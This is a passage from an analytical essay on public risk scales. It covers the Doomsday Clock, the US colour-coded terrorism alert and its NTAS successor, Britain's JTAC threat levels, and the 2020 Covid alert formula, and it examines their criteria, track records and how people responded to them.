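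On his reading, the Clock measures how urgent the state of the world feels to its keepers. Lemonick said more bluntly a year later that it measures worry. Sandberg thought that predictions of doom are rarely informative but that good ones can be "directive", meaning that they prompt people to fix the problem. This is probably the fairest defence of the Clock, and it fits Krauss's advice to watch the direction. It also limits what anybody should do with the number, which reflects only how a dozen or so experts feel. They might be too worried or not worried enough.

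### Treating the minutes as data

*The Doomsday Clock's Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being*, by Smaglik for Discover magazine, describes a 2025 study that compared the Clock's settings with death rates. As the hand moved closer to midnight, rates of death related to Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidental injury, and alcohol and drug abuse were higher, while deaths from cancer, HIV and diabetes were lower. The researchers suggest that stress about the fate of the world may affect people's health. One of them, Samuel Justin Sinclair, called the work a first step, with the limitations that implies.

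This comparison is weak evidence that frightening news harms people, though the idea is plausible. Since 1991 the board has moved the hand toward midnight twelve times and away from it once. Almost anything else that rose or fell steadily over the same decades will correlate with the Clock, even if the two are unconnected. Aging populations raised deaths from Alzheimer's disease, while effective drugs lowered deaths from HIV. We should expect unrelated trends to produce such a mix of rising and falling causes of death, and few people would attribute a fall in cancer deaths to the Clock moving closer to midnight.

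The study also depends on the settings being measurements, but Krauss had called the number arbitrary. A correlation calculated from the minutes would treat the five-minute difference between the 1963 setting (12 minutes to midnight) and the 1991 setting (17 minutes) as sixty times as large as the five-second difference between 90 and 85 seconds, although the board never claimed that ratio. Using only the order of the settings would avoid that mistake, but not the problem of shared trends. Researchers could better test whether dread of global catastrophe makes people ill by asking people how much dread they feel and then following their health.

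## The US colour-coded terrorism alert, 2002 to 2011

The United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert in March 2002. Its designers wanted police forces, companies and ordinary people to take precautions when the colour changed, whereas nobody has to do anything when the Doomsday Clock moves. The alert's record is therefore a good test of whether a headline score can lead to protective action.

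### Five colours and no criteria

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government issued a series of broad warnings that more attacks might follow. People complained that these were too general. In December 2001 Tom Ridge, who ran the new White House Office of Homeland Security, promised a standard system, and President George W. Bush created it three months later with *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002), in the Public Papers of the Presidents. The Homeland Security Advisory System had five levels:

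| Colour | Name | Officials declare it when there is | A suggested measure for federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | a low risk of attack | Train staff to use the system |
| Blue | Guarded | a general risk | Check communications with command posts |
| Yellow | Elevated | a significant risk | Increase surveillance of critical places |
| Orange | High | a high risk | Take extra precautions at public events |
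| Red | Severe | a severe risk | Close public and government buildings |

The definitions were circular, because orange meant a high risk and a high risk was whatever officials marked with orange. Readers could not tell from the table how a "general" risk differed from a "significant" one.

Bush's directive also defined risk as "both the probability of an attack occurring and its potential gravity", but gave no rule for combining the two. A fairly likely pipe bomb and a very unlikely nuclear bomb might both warrant an orange alert, though a police chief would prepare for them differently. The American Psychological Association raised this problem within weeks and suggested separating the two parts, so that yellow might mean a low probability of a very serious event. It also warned that people interpret words such as "high" and "severe" in different ways.

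Officials had to consider how credible, corroborated, specific and imminent the intelligence was, and how grave the consequences might be. These criteria were sensible, but they did not specify how much evidence justified an orange alert. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007), a study of the system by two political scientists at Stanford, points to an earlier federal plan, from January 2001, that described in detail what intelligence would trigger each level of alert.

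The system was mandatory for the federal executive branch and voluntary for everyone else. According to an official who helped design it, federal agencies and local governments had twelve months to plan what they would do at each level. The White House would then choose the colour that triggered the measures it wanted. But most agencies and local governments had more urgent work and probably assumed somebody else would write the plans, so the colours went into use without plans.

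### Nine years, mostly at yellow

The system started at yellow. Officials raised the level eight times:

| Raised | Lowered | Days | Where it applied | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | 24 September 2002 | 14 | Whole country | Possible attacks on the 9/11 anniversary |
| 7 February 2003 | 27 February 2003 | 20 | Whole country | Reports of plans to attack hotels and apartment buildings |
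| 17 March 2003 | 16 April 2003 | 30 | Whole country | The coming invasion of Iraq |
| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | 10 | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| 21 December 2003 | 9 January 2004 | 19 | Whole country | More intelligence reports before the holidays |
| 1 August 2004 | 10 November 2004 | 101 | Financial firms in and around New York and Washington | Unusually specific information about targets |
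| 7 July 2005 | 12 August 2005 | 36 | Mass transit | Bombings in London that morning |
| 10 August 2006 | After September 2008 | More than 760 | Commercial flights | A plot in Britain to bomb airliners |

The five nationwide alerts add up to 93 days, all of them before the middle of January 2004. For the other 97 percent of the system's life the national level was yellow, and it never fell to blue or green. Flights stayed at orange for so long that DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) page still showed the alert two years after the plot. (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003 with Ridge as its first secretary.)

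Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argued in *Why Terror Alert Codes Never Made Sense* (2011) that nobody lowered the level because people would have blamed DHS for failing to warn them if terrorists had struck while it was blue or green. Officials ran no such risk by leaving it at yellow. In 2009 an advisory council proposed dropping two of the five colours and making yellow the normal state. Schneier greeted the plan with sarcasm in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*. The change would have made the scale fit how officials used it, but yellow would still have meant very little.

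DHS raised the alert to red only once, in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain to the United States. The Congressional Research Service gives the British airline plot as the reason. DHS chose red partly to match the alert level in Britain, and went back to orange after three days. Even then the colour got little notice. Shapiro and Cohen found that over five days, New York's five main newspapers ran 24 stories containing the words "terror" and "alert", and only six of those mentioned the colour system. The papers paid more attention to the plot and to the new rules for hand luggage, such as the ban on liquids, which gave passengers specific instructions that the colour did not.

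Schneier also judged the system by its results, writing that attacks happened more often at yellow than at orange and that nothing happened at red. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country spent about 97 percent of the time at yellow. Most attacks would have come at yellow even if an orange day had been ten times as dangerous. An orange alert might also have deterred the attack it warned about.

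The same problem makes it hard for defenders of the system to show that an alert was right. Two quiet weeks at orange could mean that extra guards deterred an attack, that the terrorists postponed it, or that none was ever planned. By mid-2007, no alert had ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Arrests in London followed the August 2004 alert, but Shapiro and Cohen found no evidence that the alert had led to them.

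DHS did once adopt something like a stated criterion, deciding in September 2003 to raise the level only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil." In July 2005, hours after the London bombings, Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, raised the level for trains and buses while saying he had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. He lowered it a month later because there were no specific threats. It was reasonable to want extra guards on the New York subway that week, since other terrorists might have copied the London bombers. But DHS had broken its own rule, and outsiders could see this only because newspapers had reported the rule.

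### Why a colour could not make anyone act

Shapiro and Cohen point out that the federal government had no legal power to order a governor to pay for police overtime or a chemical company to double its guards. States, cities and private firms controlled most of what needed protecting, and the government could only use the alert to persuade them to act.

In the next step, they ask what would persuade a plant manager. Extra protection costs money. It is worth buying only if it costs less than the expected loss without it, which is the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance that one hits this particular plant. An alert therefore has to raise the manager's estimate of that chance. Shapiro and Cohen describe how it could do so with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence:

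Pr(attack, given an alert) = Pr(alert, given an attack) × Pr(attack) ÷ Pr(alert)

The last term includes false alarms as well as true ones, so a manager who expects many false alarms will learn little from any alert. The manager then has to divide the result by the number of possible targets, because any attack in the country will probably hit a different target.

Suppose the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 percent, the government issues an alert before 80 percent of attacks, and a thousand sites are equally likely targets. An attack would cost the manager of the targeted site $50 million, and a week of extra guards would cost $10,000. If a manager believes the government raises a false alarm in only 2 percent of quiet weeks, an alert raises her estimate of the chance of an attack somewhere from 1 percent to 29 percent. Because her site is one of a thousand, her expected loss is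 about $14,400, so she hires the guards. If she thinks false alarms come in 20 percent of quiet weeks, the same alert raises her estimate to only 4 percent. Her expected loss is then about $1,900, so she doesn't hire them.

The government could change her mind by telling her more. If it named the hundred sites the plotters were considering, and hers was one of them, her expected loss would rise to $19,400 even though she still distrusted the government. Or it could earn her trust, so that she believed the next alert without seeing evidence.

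Shapiro and Cohen prefer relying on trust to sharing evidence, because sharing evidence can expose an informant or a tapped telephone. Sites not listed as targets will also relax their security, and terrorists can then switch to them. The group that bombed Bali in October 2002 first planned to attack the American embassy in Jakarta, but chose easier targets after seeing how well guarded it was.

The colour system neither provided evidence nor built trust. The advisory that came with the May 2003 alert listed nuclear power plants, dams, government buildings, fuel farms, petrol stations, trains, bridges, tunnels and banks as possible targets, a list too broad to rule out much. It also advised businesses to get caller ID for their telephones. The designers assumed that trust already existed and had no plan to regain it once it was lost.

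Trust in any terrorism alert also tends to decline over time. When no attack follows an alert, the next one looks more like a false alarm, even if the first one prevented an attack. Hurricane forecasters don't have this problem, because people who board up their windows can usually see the storm arrive, and their preparations don't change its course.

The argument is a model of how a sensible manager would think, and real managers do not work through Bayes's rule. It also does not measure how quickly false alarms destroy trust, which is a question for experiments. It predicts that responses will weaken as alerts pass without an attack, and that narrow alerts will work better than broad ones. The August 2004 alert fits the second prediction. It named a single industry in a few cities, and when DHS lifted it, officials said the area's financial firms had permanent protection that had not existed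 before. However, DHS was judging its own alert, and New York banks had reason to worry about terrorism even without one.

### What people knew and what they did

The evidence that responses faded is better. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but did nothing so unusual for later alerts. Utah raised its own state level for the first alert but kept it at yellow for later ones because the warnings contained so little specific information. National alerts particularly annoyed rural communities, which saw no obvious threat and had to pay for most of the precautions themselves.

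Officials who wanted to respond often did not know how. In a survey for the Gilmore Commission, which advised Congress on preparing for terrorism, 60 to 80 percent of state and local organisations wanted to know more about the type, place and time of the threat. DHS ran large national exercises in 2003 and 2005, and participants in both were unsure what agencies should do at red. One state decided that it would guard its bankruptcy courts, because it expected a red alert to cause an economic slump and foreclosures, and angry farmers might then attack the judges.

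Shapiro and Cohen drew on surveys of the public by the Harvard School of Public Health (March 2003), the Pew Internet & American Life Project (August 2003) and Fox News (January 2004). In March 2003, 73 percent of people could name the current level. Fifty-seven percent thought the system gave useful information, but only 9 percent had changed their daily routine because of the alerts.

These are good results for public awareness, since few government measures are so well known that three-quarters of the public can give the latest reading. The timing helped, because the government had raised the alert to orange on 17 March and the invasion of Iraq was getting heavy television coverage. But most people who understood the alert level did nothing in response.

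Some people who carried on as normal during an alert were following official advice. In the December 2003 alert, officials advised people to keep their holiday travel plans. Kenneth Allen, who ran the Partnership for Public Warning, an advocacy group, asked Congress why nobody needed to change their behaviour if the threat was serious. When people heard of something specific to do, they did it quickly. In February 2003, Americans rushed to buy duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal their windows against a chemical attack. Schneier called the advice nonsensical, and he may have been right, but it affected what people did more than the colour did.

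### Room for a later rise, and votes

The suspicion that politicians were using the system damaged its reputation most. On 27 February 2003, less than three weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the government lowered the level from orange to yellow. It said publicly that the intelligence had changed and that the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca was over. But an anonymous official told the press that the government wanted room to raise the level when the war began. From orange, the next step would have been red, which meant closing public buildings and perhaps causing a panic. The government raised the level back to orange on 17 March.

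The Doomsday Clock's keepers have a similar problem near midnight, but they can make their steps smaller, whereas US officials had only five colours. Lowering the level was a sensible way to manage a scale with too few steps. But the day after the change, a governor who trusted the colour would have thought the danger had fallen, when officials expected it to rise.

The alert of August 2004 came three days after the Democratic convention that nominated John Kerry to run against Bush. Ridge credited the intelligence to "the president's leadership in the war against terror" when he announced the alert. Howard Dean, who had lost the nomination to Kerry, said the same day that some of the alert was probably real and some of it politics. The next day the public learned that some of the information was years old. In a Fox News poll on 3 and 4 August, 40 percent of Americans thought politics was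 at least part of the reason for raising alert levels. In a second survey that month, 38 percent of likely voters thought the government might be using alerts for political reasons. Kerry promised to scrap the colours if he won.

Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell, tested whether terrorism warnings raised President Bush's approval rating. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004), he compared the dates of warnings reported in The Washington Post between February 2001 and May 2004 with Gallup's polls. There were 26 warnings and 131 polls, according to The New York Sun's *Election Desk* column. Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 points after a warning, even after Willer allowed for the economy and other events that usually affect approval ratings. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy, which is unrelated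 to terrorism warnings, also rose.

Willer's figure covers warnings in general, including some from before the colours existed, and he did not measure how long the rise lasted. Darren Davis and Brian Silver, political scientists at Michigan State University, reached a different conclusion in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election* (2004). They had national and Michigan surveys under way when several of the warnings came out, so they could compare people interviewed before a warning with people interviewed in the six days after it. On average, the share worried about another attack rose by five points, then fell back within a week. Bush's approval did not rise, except after the warning of 17 March 2003, the day he gave Saddam Hussein an ultimatum.

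Comparing the days just before and just after a warning is a good way to rule out slower changes in opinion. But some of the groups were so small that a rise of 2.75 points would be easy to miss. Davis and Silver also found that fear no longer helped Bush by the spring of 2004. In Michigan, 59 percent of people who were not at all concerned about another attack approved of him, compared with 29 percent of those who were very concerned.

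A third study, Whitaker's 2012 University of Nebraska dissertation *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals*, examined when the warnings were issued. It found that warnings were associated with lower presidential approval, which Whitaker took as a sign that the government had timed them to help the president. His experiments found no link between people's reactions to news of a threat and their approval of the president. The timing result is suggestive at most, because Bush's approval was falling from its post-9/11 peak for most of this period, so a warning on almost any date would have followed a decline.

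It isn't clear that Bush gained anything, or that he tried to. But Ridge said after leaving office that "some people were really aggressive about raising it" and that his department had sometimes objected. Shapiro and Cohen take this as a tacit admission of political pressure, though it also suggests that DHS resisted some of that pressure. The suspicion did damage whether or not it was fair. Someone who thinks officials raise the level to win votes will expect more false alarms, and in the plant manager's calculation that is enough to keep her from hiring guards.

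### A common vocabulary, and a proposal for repair

Shapiro and Cohen called the system a failure, but they credited it with giving states, cities and federal agencies shared words for how alert they were. These had not existed before 2002. They compared emergency plans written after September 2001 and found that the plans had gradually come to use the same language and handle public warnings with more care. Washington State, for example, removed some doubtful claims about what intelligence each colour required. This benefit came from having five agreed labels, whether or not officials chose the right one on a given day.

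Their remedy would keep the colours but add specific measures that DHS had negotiated in advance with states, cities and companies, such as escorts for trucks carrying dangerous chemicals or twice the usual number of guards at certain plants. They would also agree on what kind of intelligence would justify each measure, with stronger evidence required for the more expensive ones. An alert could then declare orange for one region and call for measures A, B and C. A company that had helped write the rules could tell from the request for measure C how serious the intelligence was, without seeing any of it.

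The proposal relies on research into procedural fairness, which found that people who can't judge whether an authority deserves trust are more willing to obey it if they think it decides by a fair process. France's Vigipirate plan already tied each colour to particular steps, such as replacing public rubbish bins with plastic bags. But the French government could order those steps, while the US government would have had to negotiate for them.

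The original 2002 plan had also asked agencies to write down their measures, but they never did. Shapiro and Cohen reply that DHS had not told the agencies what evidence would trigger a level and had left industry out altogether. That explains why the first attempt produced little trust, but it does not show that busy officials would have found time for a second, much longer negotiation, which DHS never tried.

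### The 2011 replacement

In the spring of 2011 DHS replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS). DHS would now issue an alert only when it had credible information about a threat, instead of maintaining a permanent alert level. *National Terrorism Threat Level* (Zuckerman 2012, Heritage Foundation) describes two kinds of alert. An "elevated" alert would warn of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert would warn of a credible threat that was also specific and about to happen. Each would include a summary of the threat, the area affected, advice on what to do and an expiry date.

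The expiry date was a clever improvement because it let an alert end without anyone having to decide that the danger had passed. Under the old system, an official had to make that decision and sign an order to lower the level, and for years nobody dared to go below yellow.

DHS then issued nothing for more than four years. There was no alert even after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, although police across the country were on their guard. Zuckerman thought this a sign that DHS was saving its warnings for credible threats, and noted that the FBI and DHS could still send confidential bulletins to the police. Roy Brush, who coordinated NTAS for DHS, judged it effective overall in *Silent Warning* (Brush, 2014) because it helped officials inside government make decisions. But he warned of a "potential credibility gap". People had stopped believing the colours because they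 saw them too often, but they had never seen an NTAS alert and so would have no reason to trust the first one.

In 2015 DHS added a milder warning, the bulletin. The secretary can use it to tell the public about trends and developments that do not amount to a specific threat, according to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* page. DHS issued the first bulletin in December 2015. The second followed in June 2016, after a gunman murdered 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, as HSToday's *DHS Issues New Terror Alert ‘Bulletin’ After Orlando Attack* reported. DHS seems never to have used either of the two real alerts.

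The bulletins soon began to resemble the old yellow alert. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* of November 2017 described the threat environment as one of the most challenging since 9/11, and ran for six months. Under President Biden, the department often replaced one bulletin with another, which limited the value of giving them expiry dates. The seventh since January 2021, covered in Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence*, replaced a bulletin that was about to expire, and warned of a "continued heightened threat environment".

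### No bulletin in wartime

In June 2025, after American forces joined Israel's attack on Iran, DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) warned of a heightened threat at home, including minor cyberattacks. DHS's press release (2025) added that there were no specific credible threats. The bulletin expired on 22 September.

The United States and Israel began a much larger war on Iran on 28 February 2026, but this time DHS issued no bulletin. In HSToday's opinion piece *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), the former intelligence official Charles Sowell wrote that the danger of retaliation was at least as great as in June. The NTAS website carried a notice that nobody had updated it since 17 February because Congress had not funded the department. In mid-March, Salon (2026) reported that there were still no current advisories. By then, there had been an attack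 on a Michigan synagogue and shootings in Virginia and Texas. In The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026), Tom Warrick, a former DHS counterterrorism official, called the silence "baffling".

Jao, Hesson and Bose (2026), in *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats*, reported for Reuters that the White House had held back a separate warning for state and local police pending review. An official said it was badly written and offered too little insight. DHS said such reviews were normal.

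NTAS fixed some of the colour system's problems. Its warnings are written in sentences, give reasons and have an end date. But DHS has not published criteria for when it must issue a bulletin, just as it had none for an orange alert. It warned the public in June 2025 without a specific threat but did not in March 2026, during a bigger war, and nobody outside DHS can show that either decision broke a rule.

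A missing advisory is also harder to interpret than a colour. Someone who found no advisory on the NTAS page in March 2026 might have concluded that the country was safe, that officials were withholding what they knew, or that nobody was updating the page. People learned very little from a permanent yellow, and they learn just as little from an empty page unless they know that officials are still monitoring threats. Bush's 2002 directive required officials to review the colour at regular intervals. If DHS published the date of its latest review, even when it had no warning to give, readers could tell whether officials had found nothing to warn about or had stopped checking.

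Officials continued to issue written warnings after the colour-coded system ended in 2011. ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (10 September 2026) described a federal document that its reporter had reviewed, in which the FBI expressed concern that the 25th anniversary might inspire attacks. For the first anniversary, in 2002, officials had raised the alert level to orange for the whole country.

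## Britain's terrorism threat levels and the Covid alert level modelled on them

Britain also ranks the danger of terrorism on a five-level scale, which it has kept since the United States dropped its colour-coded one. The government intends the levels mainly for police officers and security managers, who should have plans ready before a level changes. In May 2020 it tried a similar scale for Covid-19, but presented it to the whole country as a guide to leaving lockdown.

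### Five threat levels, three response levels

Analysts at the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which opened in 2003, set the national threat level. JTAC is based at the headquarters of MI5, the domestic security service, and draws its staff from 16 departments and agencies, according to Heffer's *How the UK's terror threat levels work*. The analysts consider the available intelligence, what terrorists can do and hope to do, and how soon they might act.

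The levels were secret until 1 August 2006, when the government began to put the national one on the MI5 and Home Office websites. The UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006) explained the system to the public for the first time. Officials changed some of the wording in 2019, as Professional Security reported, and ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), a police page for businesses, gives the current version:

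| Threat level | An attack is, in the 2006 wording | An attack is, in the current wording | Response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | unlikely | highly unlikely | Normal |
| Moderate | possible, but not likely | possible, but not likely | Normal |
| Substantial | a strong possibility | likely | Heightened |
| Severe | highly likely | highly likely | Heightened |
| Critical | expected imminently | highly likely in the near future | Exceptional |

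The threat level describes how likely an attack is across the country. The response level describes how much protection a particular site should have, and the people in charge of security there also consider how vulnerable it is. A power station and a shopping centre can therefore respond differently to the same threat level.

In 2017 the police's National Counter Terrorism Security Office published *Advice for security managers during a heightened threat level*, since withdrawn, for managers of crowded places. It advised them to choose security measures before any change in the threat level, train their staff and rehearse each response level. The measures included lengthening shifts, closing some entrances and cancelling non-urgent visits. Managers were to put up signs showing staff the current response level, but out of public view in case a terrorist was studying the building. Most American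 agencies never wrote plans of this kind for their colour-coded threat levels.

JTAC decides the threat level and then informs ministers. Schneier (2006), in *Britain Adopts Threat Levels*, wondered whether Tony Blair wanted a political tool like the one he thought President Bush had. Leaving the decision to analysts is a sensible precaution against political use of the threat level and against the suspicion of such use, which did much damage in the United States.

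JTAC last changed the level on 30 April 2026, raising it from substantial to severe a day after an attacker stabbed two Jewish men in Golders Green, north London. The UK Government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) attributed the rise partly to the stabbing but mainly to a growing threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups in Britain. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026) still listed the level as severe in late September. In mid-October, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, was still warning that an attack was highly likely, according to Stanisland Magazine's *MI5’s Latest Warning Raises Concern of Far-Right Attacks* (2026).

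The substantial and severe threat levels both call for a heightened response, so this rise alone did not require any site to change its response level. ProtectUK (2026) asked organisations to review their security plans, and police forces reviewed theirs. The government announced £25 million for policing and protecting Jewish communities, though the stabbing would probably have led to that spending without the rise.

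The government said the threat had been growing "for some time", but the level had not changed since February 2022. A scale with so few steps can't show a gradual increase.

### The reduction before 7 July 2005

On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's Underground and a bus. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) had lowered the threat level six weeks earlier. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, investigated whether the reduction had made the attack easier (ISC, 2006).

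At the time the scale was secret and had seven levels. JTAC had raised the level to "severe general" in November 2003 because of credible intelligence about a plot, which the authorities then disrupted. The level stayed there through 2004 as other plots came to light. By May 2005 investigators had followed up their remaining leads and discounted them. MI5's head, Eliza Manningham-Buller, told the committee that MI5 had also believed, wrongly, that the 2004 arrests had weakened the terrorists. On 26 May JTAC lowered the level to "substantial", writing that no group then had both the intent and the capability to attack Britain.

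The ISC concluded that the reduction was "not unreasonable" given what the analysts knew. It thought the lower level, "substantial", might still have been too high under JTAC's definitions, which required a group with the capability and a current intent to attack. JTAC had not lowered the level further because it was seeing so much worrying activity, and it had told its readers that an attack "might well be mounted" without warning.

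The committee also found that the reduction changed almost nothing. Security on the Underground depended on a separate threat level for land transport, which was already at "substantial" and stayed there. Nobody told the transport companies that the national level had been lowered. The Metropolitan Police said the change made no material difference to how it deployed officers. The ISC therefore thought it unlikely that the lower level had affected the chances of stopping the bombers, but it questioned the use of a level that could change with little or no practical effect.

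These findings clear JTAC of making the attack easier, but the level was still not a good guide to the danger. JTAC had no intelligence about a plot, and people who saw the lower level could easily conclude that there was no plot. MI5 had come across two of the bombers on the edges of other investigations but had not recognised their importance. The director of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, told the committee that there had been conspiracies "about which we essentially knew nothing". An intelligence service that loses track of its targets will have fewer plots to report, so its threat level may fall while the danger grows.

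The ISC asked JTAC to show the limits of its intelligence in a standard way alongside each level. Charles Clarke, the Home Secretary, had told the committee how hard it was to build a system that prompts action when there is no intelligence. He was right that officials can't guard every station against every unknown group, but they could publish a second rating of how much of the threat they think they can see. In May 2005, "substantial, with poor visibility" would have been a more useful warning than "substantial" alone.

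The committee also wanted the public to know more. The *New York Times* had obtained the May assessment, and press reports suggested that the agencies had seen no danger weeks before the bombings, but few mentioned the warning that an attack might still come. The government published the levels three months after the ISC's report.

### The level in force before other attacks

JTAC went up to critical after the bombings. It came down to severe general on 21 July, hours before four more men tried and failed to set off bombs in London, and then went straight back up, as The Independent's *Level of terrorist threat is lowered* reported. These were the levels around some well-known attacks:

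| Attack | Level just before | JTAC's next move |
|---|---|---|
| London bombings, 7 July 2005 | Substantial | Up to critical |
| Failed London bombings, 21 July 2005 | Severe general | Up to critical |
| Manchester Arena bombing, May 2017 | Severe | Up to critical |
| Parsons Green train bombing, September 2017 | Severe | Up to critical |
| Murder of the MP David Amess, October 2021 | Substantial | None until the Liverpool explosion |
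| Explosion outside a Liverpool hospital, November 2021 | Substantial | Up to severe |
| Manchester synagogue attack, October 2025 | Substantial | None until the Golders Green stabbing |
| Golders Green stabbing, April 2026 | Substantial | Up to severe |

Five of the eight attacks in the table happened when the level was substantial, but the table leaves out many attacks and, like the American comparison of yellow with orange, doesn't adjust for how long each level lasted. None of the attacks contradicts the level in force, because even substantial means an attack is likely. JTAC has never published a national level below substantial, so it has never publicly rated an attack as unlikely.

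The last column shows that in six of the eight cases the level rose straight after the attack. Sky News' *How the UK's terror threat levels work* (2026) lists four occasions since 2006 when the level reached critical: two after the 2017 bombings, one after an attempted car bombing at Glasgow airport in 2007, and one after the discovery of the 2006 plot to blow up airliners. Newswav's *Why has the UK terror threat level been raised to ‘severe’* explains that critical has only ever lasted a matter of days, usually until the police have arrested suspects or are confident that no second attack is coming.

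Raising the level after an attack is sensible because the bomber may have accomplices. But a shop manager who waited for the level to reach critical before hiring guards would have hired them the day after the Manchester bombing. In 2003 and August 2006, by contrast, the level rose after the agencies had found a plot before anyone could carry it out. JTAC can give early warning when it has intelligence, but otherwise it tends to learn of an attack at the same time as the public.

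Some reductions have, by bad luck, come shortly before an attack. In November 2019 JTAC lowered the level from severe to substantial for the first time in five years. The Home Secretary, Priti Patel, warned that an attack might still occur "without further warning", according to The Week's *Terror threat level lowered for first time in two years*. Later that month a convicted terrorist killed two people near London Bridge. Her warning was correct, but it could have been given at any level, so it gave people no reason to behave differently when the level was substantial.

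### What "highly likely" commits JTAC to

Saying that an attack is highly likely means little without a time period. If the chance of an attack is 5 percent in any given week, the chance of at least one is 74 percent over six months and 93 percent over a year. An analyst could honestly describe this same danger as highly unlikely this week, likely within six months and highly likely within a year. Under the current definitions, those descriptions correspond to threat levels of low, substantial and severe.

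Severe cannot be falsified either, because it has no stated time period. If a year passes without an attack, one may still be coming. The government wrote in 2006 that the levels express the likelihood of an attack "in the near term", but did not define the phrase. The 2019 wording made this more confusing, because critical now differs from severe only by the words "in the near future". If severe already refers to the near term, the two levels mean nearly the same thing. The secret 2005 scale was clearer, since critical meant an attack within days, or two weeks at most.

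In May 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, explained the April rise to Parliament and said that severe means an attack is highly likely "in the next six months" (Jarvis, *National security developments and the national threat level*). Police Professional's *Forces on alert as terror threat level raised* (2026) had given the same period on the day of the change, but the Home Office statement it quoted gave none. The government's news story, the ProtectUK page and *UK National Threat Level* (Jarvis, 2026), a letter sent that day to the chair of a parliamentary committee, also left the period out. Taylor, the head of Counter Terrorism Policing, made a weaker claim in *Statement on threat level*, telling the public that it was "highly likely that a terrorist attack could happen", which would be true in almost any year.

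The six-month version is an improvement because it gave the April warning an end date of 30 October 2026. But the government's page *Terrorism and national emergencies* states that threat levels have no expiry date, so if JTAC leaves the level at severe, the six months presumably start again each day. JTAC may also lower the level before six months have passed. The previous severe period lasted only from November 2021 to February 2022, too short to test a six-month forecast.

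The other problem is what counts as an attack. Jarvis told Parliament that MI5 and the police had stopped 19 late-stage plots since 2020, or about one every four months. If such plots turn up at random at that rate, about 78 percent of six-month periods will contain at least one. A forecast that counted foiled plots would therefore probably have come true at any time since 2020, whatever the threat level. Counting only attacks that hurt somebody would make the forecast more likely to be wrong, but more useful to a hospital.

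Six months without an attack would not prove JTAC wrong, since "highly likely" allows for some misses. Testing calibration requires a percentage and a long record. British intelligence analysts share a yardstick on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent, but the public definitions of the threat levels don't include it. If JTAC adopted that figure and defined what counts as an attack, outsiders could check whether attacks occurred in about 16 to 18 of 20 six-month periods at severe. This would take at least ten years, and successful policing would make the forecast probabilities look too high.

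Stricter criteria cause their own problems, as Australia has found. Its level has been "probable" since August 2024, and the next level, "expected", requires intelligence about a specific attack. In June 2026, six months after gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish event on Bondi Beach, the intelligence chief Mike Burgess said he had no such intelligence, but that political violence was becoming more likely than "probable" suggests. Xinhua's *Australia facing unprecedented number of terror threats* (2026) reported his view that the system was not designed for current conditions. Burgess kept to the published rule, which is more honest than changing the level without one, but he had to use a speech to explain why the level was too low, and few people listen to such speeches.

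Jarvis has ordered a review of the British levels too, partly because they cover only terrorism, not threats from states such as Iran and Russia. Adding those threats would make the level harder to interpret, just as adding climate change did for the Doomsday Clock. JTAC's 2006 level covered international terrorism, whereas today's covers all forms, so "severe" already means something different in 2026 than it did in 2006.

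The government asks little of the public at any level. In 2006 it wrote that the levels "do not require specific responses from the public", and after the rises of 2021 and 2026 it advised people to stay alert but not alarmed. Going to work as usual when the level is severe is consistent with that advice. The ISC called the old system confusing to the public and, more worryingly, to officials and ministers. But its evidence on public confusion came mostly from press coverage and official witnesses, and the levels were still secret then, so it can't show how well people understand the published ones.

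### R plus the number of infections

On 10 May 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson told the country how it would leave its first Covid lockdown. A new Joint Biosecurity Centre would run a Covid alert level, much as the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) runs the terrorism threat level. The scale went from one, meaning the disease was no longer present in the UK, to five, meaning a serious risk that it would overwhelm the health service.

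A slide then showed about 27 million viewers the formula for the level, "COVID alert level = R (rate of infection) + number of infections". R, the reproduction number, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Viewers soon tried adding R to the number of infections. Willshire, in The Spectator, quoted a typical attempt, with 183,000 infections and an R of 0.7, which gives an alert level of 183,000.7 on a scale of one to five. The main flaw is that R hardly affects the total. If R rose from 0.7 to 3, roughly its value before lockdown, the epidemic would go from shrinking to growing rapidly, but the sum would rise by only 2.3, less than if three more people were infected. The size of the total is a lesser problem, because a further rule could convert large totals into five bands.

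The result also depends on the units used to count infections. Counting them in thousands gives 183 + 0.7, and counting them in millions gives 0.183 + 0.7, so R goes from a negligible part of the total to most of it, though the disease hasn't changed. R is a ratio and infections are a count, and no fact about epidemics determines how many infections are equivalent to one unit of R. The Conversation's *Coronavirus why the maths behind COVID alert levels makes no sense* called the equation nonsense.

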